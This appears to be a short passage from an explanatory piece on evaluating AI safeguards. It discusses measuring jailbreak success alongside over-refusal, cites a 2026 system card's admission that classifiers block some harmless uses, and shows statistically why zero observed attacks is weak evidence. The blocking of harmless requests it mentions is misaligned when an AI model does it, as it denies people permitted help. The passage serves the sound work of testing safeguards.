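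Evaluators should measure attack success and over-refusal on the same version of the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and acknowledges that the classifiers will block some harmless uses to leave a wider safety margin. To weigh such a trade-off, readers need to know how hard people tried to break the system and how many harmless requests it blocked.

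Finding no successful attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, testers need about 3,000 independent attempts that all fail, and the result applies only to the kinds of attack they tried. The judge must also make very few errors. If testers try each request 100 times, the judge can mislabel only about one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful before its errors alone make more than 1% of requests look like successful attacks. People would therefore have to check the apparent successes by hand.
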